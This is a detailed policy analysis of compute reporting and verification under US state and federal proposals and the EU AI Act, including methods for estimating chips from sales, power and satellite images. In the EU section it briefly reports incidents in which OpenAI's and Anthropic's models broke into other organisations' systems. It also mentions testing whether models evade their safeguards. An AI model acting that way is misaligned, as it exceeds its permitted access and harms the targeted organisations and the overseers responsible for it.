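California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents. They must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. An official could learn from these summaries that a company is using an unreleased model.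 But SB 53 does not require companies to report how they divide their compute, or even the total used for a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026, and will require large developers to register with the state. After amendments this year, it closely follows California's law. The register should show officials which large developers exist and who owns them, but it does not appear to include figures on how much compute they have or how they divide it.

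Illinois passed a frontier-model bill, SB 315, shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill adds outside audits from 2028. An auditor examining a company's safety practices may come across records of chip use, but the law isn't known to require a count or breakdown of chip-days.

If a developer accepts that these laws cover it, an official can infer that it has trained, or started training, at least one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Reaching that threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days at the example site. But the developer would have the same duties if it had used ten times as much compute.

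### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds duties for developers that spend heavily. A developer is "large" if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, and "very large" if it has spent at least $10 billion. Both categories also require a minimum revenue.

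Each large developer would have to file a yearly disclosure statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, listing the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. With each new model, the developer would also publish a report on the model's release date, languages, intended uses and risks. Neither list of required information includes compute, so the bill, at least in the July version, would not provide figures on how compute is divided.

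The closest it comes is the definition of development spending, which covers training, fine-tuning and evaluation but apparently not the cost of serving customers. A company has to calculate this figure to know which duties apply to it, but the disclosure statement does not include it. If it did, the Under Secretary could compare the figure with the company's total spending on chips and cloud services to estimate roughly how much goes into new models.

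The bill's long section on "independent verification" concerns safety rather than compute. A very large developer would hire a licensed organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether its safety measures are adequate. The assessors could demand access to any records and systems reasonably necessary for their work, which might include logs of training runs. They would report to the Under Secretary on risks and how well the company manages them, but would have no duty to account for the company's chips.

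The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, an initial order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The government would then have to check whether the training had stopped, which outsiders could not do in September, and the summary describes no method for doing this.

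The bill has made little progress. It was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, as of mid-September, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor.

Trahan is now rewriting it. She released a new summary on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version would have barred states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for frontier models, and might also have blocked a state law on compute reports. The new version would let stricter state laws stand.

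*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. To assess this, a regulator would probably need to know how much compute a company gives to its own AI agents, so the new requirements might lead to the kind of figure that the July version lacks. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

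The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with a Republican in the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies some opportunities for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain.

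### The case for compulsory reports, and the objections

A legal duty to report makes every large developer answer officials' questions, with the same questions and the same date for all. Under the Defense Production Act, companies could not have refused as easily as several did when senators asked about staff numbers. BIS would also have learned about large runs up to six months before they began, in time to ask about safety. Even an unchecked report is useful, because it commits the company to a specific claim that an inspector, a chip seller's records or a former employee might later contradict.

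Republicans in Congress objected early to Biden's use of a defence law, and a House subcommittee held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI". They worried that a president could use a law about industrial capacity to regulate a whole commercial technology. BIS replied in its notice that the law explicitly allows studies of industry, that makers of military equipment already use AI, and that the government needs to know which models are reliable enough for defence.

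The reply is convincing for a survey of who has which chips, but less so for permanent quarterly reports on the safety of commercial products. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. The power was also temporary as of 2024, due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. A new statute would be a firmer basis, but Congress has yet to pass one.

The Trump administration called the order's requirements unnecessarily burdensome. The 333 hours of reporting a year hardly support this on their own, since they equal about two months of one person's work at a company that spends billions on chips. The thresholds also exempt small firms. Congressman Scott Franklin made the same argument for the FRONTIER Act, saying in the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone.

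Companies have a better reason to worry about leaks. BIS would have held a list of the largest clusters and details of how developers protect their weights, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. It could have reduced the risk by collecting less information about security and more about quantities, which would also have been more useful to officials interested in compute.

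Fixed reporting thresholds become outdated as chips and algorithms improve. BIS wrote in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations exceeded the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so the first reports might have contained mostly plans. As chips improve, more developers exceed the thresholds. A cluster needs only 40,000 chips to reach 10²⁰ operations per second if they are 2.5 times as fast as those at the example site. But better algorithms may let a model trained below the training threshold match the capabilities of an older one trained above it.

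BIS meant to update its thresholds from time to time. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review them at least every two years but could only raise them. This would keep the number of covered companies small, but if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to change the law to lower the thresholds.

The rules also differ in which training they add together. BIS proposed a threshold for each training run, so a developer might have argued that 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning were separate runs and that both were exempt. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count all the training behind a model together, which in this example is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

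Neither method is suited to finding out how a company divides its compute, because both apply only to models that have passed a threshold. A rule meant to find that out would have to require anyone who controls more than a certain number of chips to report how many chip-days went to training, internal research and serving customers.

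## Notifications and binding information requests in the European Union

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to report certain models based on how much compute was used to train them. No American law does this. The reports go to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to fine companies that ignore its questions or answer them falsely. The fines let the Commission compel answers about compute, but it has few ways to check whether those answers are true.

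### What a provider must report

These duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a general-purpose AI model and put it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The 100,000-chip example site could do that much training in about 42 minutes.

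The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. Its provider must then evaluate the model, protect it against cyberattacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, as it explains in its answers to common questions. It can therefore lower the threshold as well as raise it, whereas the July version of the American FRONTIER Act allowed only increases.

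A provider whose model meets the 10²⁵ threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The two weeks begin when the model meets the threshold or when the provider learns that it will. Companies have to reserve chips for a large run in advance, so they will usually know before training ends that the model will meet the threshold.

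A company that decided on 16 April to train on the whole example site for 90 days would have to notify the Commission by 30 April. Under the American proposal for quarterly reports, it would have until 15 July.

The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means an estimate of its training compute. The Act does not require another notification when a company pauses or restarts training, so OpenAI would not have had to report its September pause this way.

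Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. It must cover the compute used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk.

An official can use these figures to estimate how many chips a company used. If a run took 30 days and 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each chip did as much work per day as those at the example site, the company used about 10,000 chips on average. With their servers, that many H100s would consume about 9.2 gigawatt-hours in 30 days, which the official could compare with the energy figure. But a provider that does not know its energy consumption may estimate it from the compute, and the comparison would then give the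 official no new information.

The Act's reporting duties also leave several gaps:

- They concern individual models. A provider does not have to report how many chips it has or how it divides them among training, research and customers.
- Narrow models are exempt, however much compute they use. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only play chess or predict the weather.
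- Models that a company keeps to itself may be exempt. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trained a large model only to speed up its own research might argue that it had nothing to notify.
- Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

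### Two ways to estimate training compute

The Act counts all computing meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore count toward the same total, as they do under California's SB 53. Computing used to serve customers does not count.

In an annex to the guidelines, the Commission describes two methods of estimating the total. Under the hardware-based approach, the provider counts chips and time, as in the earlier sum for the example site:

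Training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × theoretical speed of each chip × utilisation

For 10,000 of the example site's chips running for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, this gives:

10,000 × 2,592,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the architecture-based approach, the provider starts from the model and its data instead. For the standard design of language model, the formula is:

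Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words into which developers divide text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need:

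6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two results could describe the same run, since they differ by only 2 percent.

The second formula needs adjusting for some models. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the provider should then count only those parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts, using about two operations per parameter for each token, but may learn from only some of them. Counting six operations per parameter for every token would then overstate the total.

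A provider may use any method if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. This margin is reasonable for honest estimates, because utilisation alone can change the result by about a quarter in either direction, but it makes the threshold imprecise. A provider that estimated 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith would appear to be below the threshold, although the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

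The same 30 percent margin covers much more computing when the run is larger. The 90-day run on the whole example site comes to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 30 percent of that is 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than nine times the European threshold. The margin does not entitle a provider to leave out part of the training, but an official who saw only the total could not distinguish an omission of that size from ordinary uncertainty.

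An official can learn more by asking for the inputs to both formulas. If the chip count and training time imply twice as much compute as the parameters and tokens, the provider needs to explain the difference. This comparison would catch careless mistakes, but a company that wanted to mislead the Commission could make the two sets of numbers agree.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to its *Article 91* page. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

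The Commission could clearly ask a provider how it estimated the compute for a named model. It is less clear whether the Commission could ask a company to list all its chips and say what each one did. The Commission could argue that it needs the list to check whether the company has failed to notify it of a model. The company could reply that the Act regulates models rather than data centres. No public account suggests that the Commission has tried this.

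Evaluations give the Commission access to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can conduct them when the answers to an information request are insufficient to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch what the evaluators do.

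The Commission can appoint outside experts, and must consider whether those experts have had contracts with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it has no veto, whereas OpenAI often has a veto under its voluntary agreements with assessors.

An evaluator with the weights could count the parameters to check one of the two inputs to the architecture-based formula. The number of training tokens is harder to check. If the provider of the 100-billion-parameter model claimed to have used 10 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, its estimate would fall to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. The weights would not directly reveal the false claim. A model trained on more data usually performs better, but performance also depends on the quality of the data and the training method.

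Training logs would be better evidence. An evaluator with the same access as employees might find them, along with records of which chips trained the model and when. But the regulation concerns access to the model, and it is unclear whether the Commission could demand records of how the company trained it. The infrastructure that hosts a finished model may also be in a different data centre from the chips that trained it.

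An inspector could check a chip count more reliably by entering the data centre. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a power to inspect providers' premises, but it applies to AI systems (products built on models) rather than the models themselves. The power seems to cover a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model, since the AI Office supervises such products. It is unclear whether inspectors investigating a chatbot could also examine training records, and many of the largest data centres are outside the EU.

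The implementing regulation also provides for companies to send information in real or near-real time through APIs, the interfaces that let programs exchange data. The Commission would decide how this works and for how long. It could in principle receive figures on chip use this way, much sooner than by exchanging letters. But the provision covers only how companies send information, so the Commission would need another legal basis to demand the figures. The figures would still come from the company's own systems.

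Providers that ignore a request, give a false answer or obstruct an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for ignoring requests and denying access. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 of the Act sets a single maximum for all these offences. The lower figures match a different article, on false information given to national authorities.

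The following table compares these powers and duties as ways of checking a compute figure:

| Power or duty | What the Commission obtains | Can it test a compute figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification at 10²⁵ FLOP | An estimate for one model | No |
| Technical documentation | Compute, training time and energy for one model | Only whether the figures agree with one another |
| Article 91 request | Written answers and documents | Only whether they agree with one another and with earlier answers |
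| Article 92 evaluation | Access to the model, possibly with weights and code | Partly, by counting parameters and perhaps by reading training logs |
| Fines | No information | No, but a false answer becomes riskier |

### A year of informal talks

The rules for general-purpose models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how to assess and reduce systemic risks. In the European Commission's FAQ answer *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says it will continue and may intensify them.

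Such talks let the AI Office find out more quickly than by letter how a company arrived at a figure like training compute. But before August 2026, a company faced no fine under these rules for leaving something out. The Commission hasn't published what it learned, so outsiders can't tell whether the talks produced any useful compute figures.

The talks affected which companies later received formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the security request to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Christoph also notes that companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect more trust, while those that did not, such as Meta, can expect more requests and more detailed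 questions.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers took effect, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

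In one set of questions, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they protected their models from theft by people or by AI, and how much access they gave outside evaluators. It also asked how they responded to safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitored the use of models after release.

The other set concerned copyright. It went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

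Reports differ on how many companies received each set. Euractiv and Mondaq say that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies received the security questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to about 30, so the total of more than 30 reported elsewhere may cover both sets.

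The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found that the documents these two companies volunteered were insufficient.

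None of the public accounts mentions a question about compute, but the Commission has not published the requests, so they may include one. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk and to have prepared the necessary documentation. If the AI Office asked for the full technical documentation, the replies would include training compute. But the known questions are about security, evaluation, monitoring and copyright, so the answers would probably give an official little information about how much compute a company has.

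The deadline for replies is also not public. The law requires the Commission to set one, and the implementing regulation allows an extension if a provider asks in time and gives good reasons. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If all the requests went out on 24 August, those replies arrived within 48 days.

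Little else is known about the replies. The Commission does not appear to have published any of them by early December, or to have announced a fine or a formal model evaluation in response to them. Little can be inferred from this about the quality of the answers, since officials may still be checking them or asking further questions in private.

### What binding force adds to a letter

The Commission seems to have got answers from more companies than the American senators did, and much sooner than EIA will from its planned survey. Companies could refuse the senators with few consequences, but a provider that refuses the Commission risks a fine, which Christoph calculates could exceed €9 billion for a company as large as Alphabet.

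The first requests may have been less binding than the law allows, however. According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request from the AI Office about an AI system, though it can be fined for a false reply. For models, Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information. But according to Euractiv, a company that ignores the first request risks a fine for not answering only if the Commission sends another. A company could probably use this process to delay its answer by some weeks.

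Companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. Legal experts disagree about whether it covers the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen maintains the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The disagreement matters for tracking compute because the largest training run at any given time is usually for an unreleased model. If the Act did not apply until release, the Commission would learn about such runs too late.

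Formal requests are also too slow to follow a short event. If the Commission had asked OpenAI about its pause on 25 September, and the answer had taken as long as the August replies may have taken, it would have arrived on 12 November, six weeks after training resumed. The Commission would also have had to connect the question to one of OpenAI's duties under the Act, such as reducing systemic risk. In urgent cases the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings, for instance by ordering a company to keep a model off the market. Compliance with such an order is much easier to check than a halt to training, because customers would notice if the model were available.

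The threat of a fine probably makes companies more careful, since lawyers and managers will review an answer that could cost 3 percent of turnover. It also gives honest companies a reason to keep good records. But the Commission cannot fine a company for a false compute figure unless it discovers that the figure is false. If a company thought the chance of discovery was one in a hundred, a €9 billion fine would have an expected cost of only €90 million.

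The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models so that it does not have to rely only on what providers tell it about safety, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By observing how a model behaves in these environments, testers could find out whether it helps with cyberattacks or evades its safeguards, but not how many chips the company used to train it or how the company was using its other chips at the time.

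## Comparing a company's account with chip sales, cloud records, power supply and satellite images

Other organizations also hold records of an AI company's computing power, including the chip seller or cloud provider, the electricity utility, and the local authority that approved the generators. Anyone can also buy a satellite image of a data center's roof for a few hundred dollars. These sources are good evidence of how much computing power exists, but much weaker evidence of what it is being used for.

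### Chip sales and shipments

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, so its sales records are the obvious place to start. A government with legal power over Nvidia could ask it for a list of every large buyer, with chip types, quantities and delivery dates. An H100 costs roughly $25,000, so the 100,000-chip example site would show up in those records as about $2.5 billion in purchases.

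Outsiders do not have that list, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, gets fairly close using public accounts. It takes Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from computing products, splits it among types of chip using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price per chip to get the approximate number sold.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8 percent above his total, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15 percent below. The Blackwell figure is the better test of the model, because Epoch AI had already used Huang's Hopper total to set its Hopper prices.

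Other chipmakers disclose less than Nvidia. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in those for Trainium, the chip that Amazon designs for its own data centres. Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs, but it buys them from Broadcom, which oversees their production, so an outside company knows how many Google buys.

Working out who owns the chips is harder than counting them. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. The results can be far off for a single company. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Meta had said in January of that year that it planned to buy 340,000, but never confirmed whether it bought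 that many.

An official could check much of a company's account against Nvidia's sales records, but would also need records from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which buy many of the chips and resell them. Owners also resell and scrap chips, which probably last three to six years, and a smuggled chip is recorded as a normal sale to its first buyer. Sales records therefore give the maximum number of chips a buyer could have from those sellers, and someone still has to check where the chips are now.

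### The know-your-customer proposal for cloud providers

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use for training and inference, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to a competing developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A government that relied on sales records alone would wrongly conclude that SpaceXAI uses those chips. SpaceXAI's contracts and bills would show who does.

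Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government put such records to use. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, find out who ultimately owns them and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim would give similar duties to companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute:

1. When a customer orders enough compute to pass a threshold, the provider verifies its registration, its directors and the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. It also asks what the compute is for, in general terms.
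2. If the total is unclear at the start, the provider adds up the customer's chip-hours as they accumulate, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
3. If the customer reaches the threshold before the checks are complete, the provider cuts off access.
4. The provider reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile to the Department of Commerce, and keeps records on the rest.

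The government would write the profile, which might include companies that are on sanctions lists, have unclear funding or have strong ties to a country of concern, as well as requests for far more compute than the leading models need. An ordinary American developer could pass the threshold without matching any of these, and would then appear only in the provider's files. A government that wanted to track the development of frontier models would do better to ask for information on every customer above the threshold, which providers would already have collected.

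Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the level at the total FLOP used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023, and reviewing it regularly. They gave no number, but outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, a developer renting 30,000 of the example site's chips would set off the two warnings after about 10 and 15 days and reach that total after about 19 days.

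The provider knows the type of chip and the hours, but not the utilisation. If it counted each chip at its theoretical speed, the same customer would reach the threshold in under eight days, so the rule would have to specify one method of counting. The total also includes experiments and repeated attempts, which Egan and Heim estimate can bring a developer's use to two to four times the compute of the final training run.

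### What a provider can see without reading its customer's data

To bill a customer, a cloud provider needs to know how many chips the customer used, what type they were and for how many hours. It also knows how the chips are networked, because large customers specify this in their orders. A training run usually needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, while serving a model to users can be spread over many smaller groups. The layout is therefore a clue to whether the customer is training a model or serving one, and the provider can see it without inspecting any code, data or model.

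Renting a tightly linked cluster is only a clue that a customer is training a model, because the customer can later serve users from the same cluster. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's work. Egan and Heim accept that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, and they leave oversight of inference for later work. Under their scheme, a government would learn which customers use a great deal of compute, but not how they divide it between training and inference.

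A developer could also hide the size of a project by spreading it over several providers or subsidiaries, just as people split up deposits to avoid the reports that American banks file on cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names they have in common. Competition law might restrict this, and they recommend that the government publish guidance on it. Splitting a run also has a technical drawback, since developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections.

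The banks' experience gives some reason to doubt that cloud providers would report diligently at first. American regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules for more than a decade, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Cloud providers may have another reason to be lenient, because the largest of them have invested in the developers that rent from them.

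The scheme has a larger gap for developers that own their data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, but Google, Meta and SpaceXAI run models on their own chips, so no outside provider bills them by the hour. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies could monitor and record their own use, and think the president would probably need to issue a new order to require it. But those records would still be the company's own account. To check them, a government would have to rely on chip sellers, utilities and satellite images, none of which can show how many hours of computing each project used.

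### What became of the American proposals

The Department of Commerce proposed a know-your-customer rule on 29 January 2024, three days after it sent its survey to AI developers. The rule would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run programmes to identify their customers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes the target as foreign customers, including those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

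That scope made the rule much less useful for tracking frontier AI development, since it would not have covered an American developer renting computing power from an American provider. AGORA's March 2025 copy lists the rule as not enacted, and the department does not appear to have finished it since.

Export controls were a second route. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set up ways for approved data centres to receive them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Once the rule was gone, no American export control would restrict renting compute over the internet, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

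Some narrower controls remained. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes guidance under which a seller may need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if the seller knows they will be used to train models for Chinese parties for certain military purposes. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework* notes that an October 2024 programme for approving foreign data centres in advance also stayed in place. Both give companies a reason to question their customers, but neither gives the government regular figures on how much computing power each customer uses.

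On 26 February 2026 the Department of Commerce sent a replacement draft rule on global access to AI chips to other agencies for review. BusinessToday's *US Withdraws Proposed Rule on Global AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the draft included a possible requirement for foreign governments to invest in American data centres. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that the draft never reached the Federal Register, so the withdrawal changed no existing duty. American cloud providers therefore still seem to have no general duty to tell the government about their largest AI customers.

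### Grid connections and permits

Electricity records cover both rented and company-owned data centres. A utility knows the capacity of each connection and measures the power flowing through it with its own meter. Local authorities hold air-quality permits, which list diesel backup generators and gas turbines, often with the capacity of each, and building permits, which may include floor plans and the number of halls.

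Colossus 1 shows how to turn power into an estimate of chips. In early 2025 it had about 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts (MW), according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems. That gives:

300,000 kilowatts ÷ 200,000 chips = 1.5 kilowatts per chip

A 150 MW site with similar equipment would then hold about:

150,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts = 100,000 chips

The same data centre also shows how the estimate can fail. The Memphis utility announced in May 2025 that it was supplying xAI with 150 MW and that the company had asked for another 150 MW. An official who knew only the 150 MW supply figure would have estimated that Colossus had 100,000 chips, half the real number. The site also had gas turbines, whose output the utility's meter does not measure.

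Permits did not give the right number of turbines either, and officials needed an aerial photograph to learn how many xAI had installed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but a photograph taken from a chartered aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra ones. It later got approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

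### How the answer shifts with cooling and newer chips

A figure of 150 MW can mean the whole site or only its computing equipment. The eight-chip H100 unit mentioned earlier draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, making 1.45 kilowatts per chip. To include cooling and other losses at full load, it normally multiplies by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and by 1.4 for others. If the 150 MW covers only computing equipment, the site could power about 103,000 H100s. If it covers the whole site, it could power between 74,000 and 86,000.

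Newer chips use more power each but do much more work with it. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts each site's computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its peak speed with 8-bit numbers. The power and compute figures below come from Epoch AI's *Data Centers* and, for Horinger in China, its *Huawei Horinger*. Dividing these figures gives the last two columns.

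| Site | Power of computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents on 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 | 178,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 | 118,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 | 185,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 | 181,000 |
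| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 | 71,000 |

At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, a 150 MW site would have about 1.8 times as much compute as it would with H100s. Each Blackwell chip of the kind installed at Abilene is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the site would hold fewer chips, roughly 74,000. At 40 percent utilisation, it could pass the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 days, compared with 28 days with H100s. Huawei's chips would provide less than half as much compute as Abilene's from the same electricity.

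An official who knows a building's power but not its type of chip can be wrong about its compute by a factor of two or more. The seller's records would show which chips the owner bought. Without those records, Epoch AI infers the type from what each owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

Electricity bills need one more correction, because they show consumption and the calculation uses capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity. If a site reported average consumption of 150 MW, for example in the energy survey that EIA plans, its capacity would be about 190 to 250 MW.

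### Counting fans from space

Analysts recognise a large AI data centre by its surroundings. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment on or beside a big building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It finds candidates mostly through news reports, company announcements and other databases, then buys detailed images and searches for permits. Once it has identified the type of cooling, it counts the units and their fans and estimates the computing power they could serve:

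Power of computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. From there the calculation continues as above, from power to chips.

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI reports near-perfect estimates in both cases where it could learn the true cooling capacity, but two cases are few, and the specifications of cooling products would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction. The model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures available for comparison, but Epoch AI had used those same figures to adjust the model. Its estimate that the true power is within a factor of 1.4 of the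 model's result in 80 percent of cases is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy.

For a site estimated at 150 MW, that factor gives a range of 107 to 210 MW. At 1.5 kW per chip, that is 71,000 to 140,000 chips. This estimate would expose an operator that declared 50,000 chips at the example site, but not one that declared 80,000.

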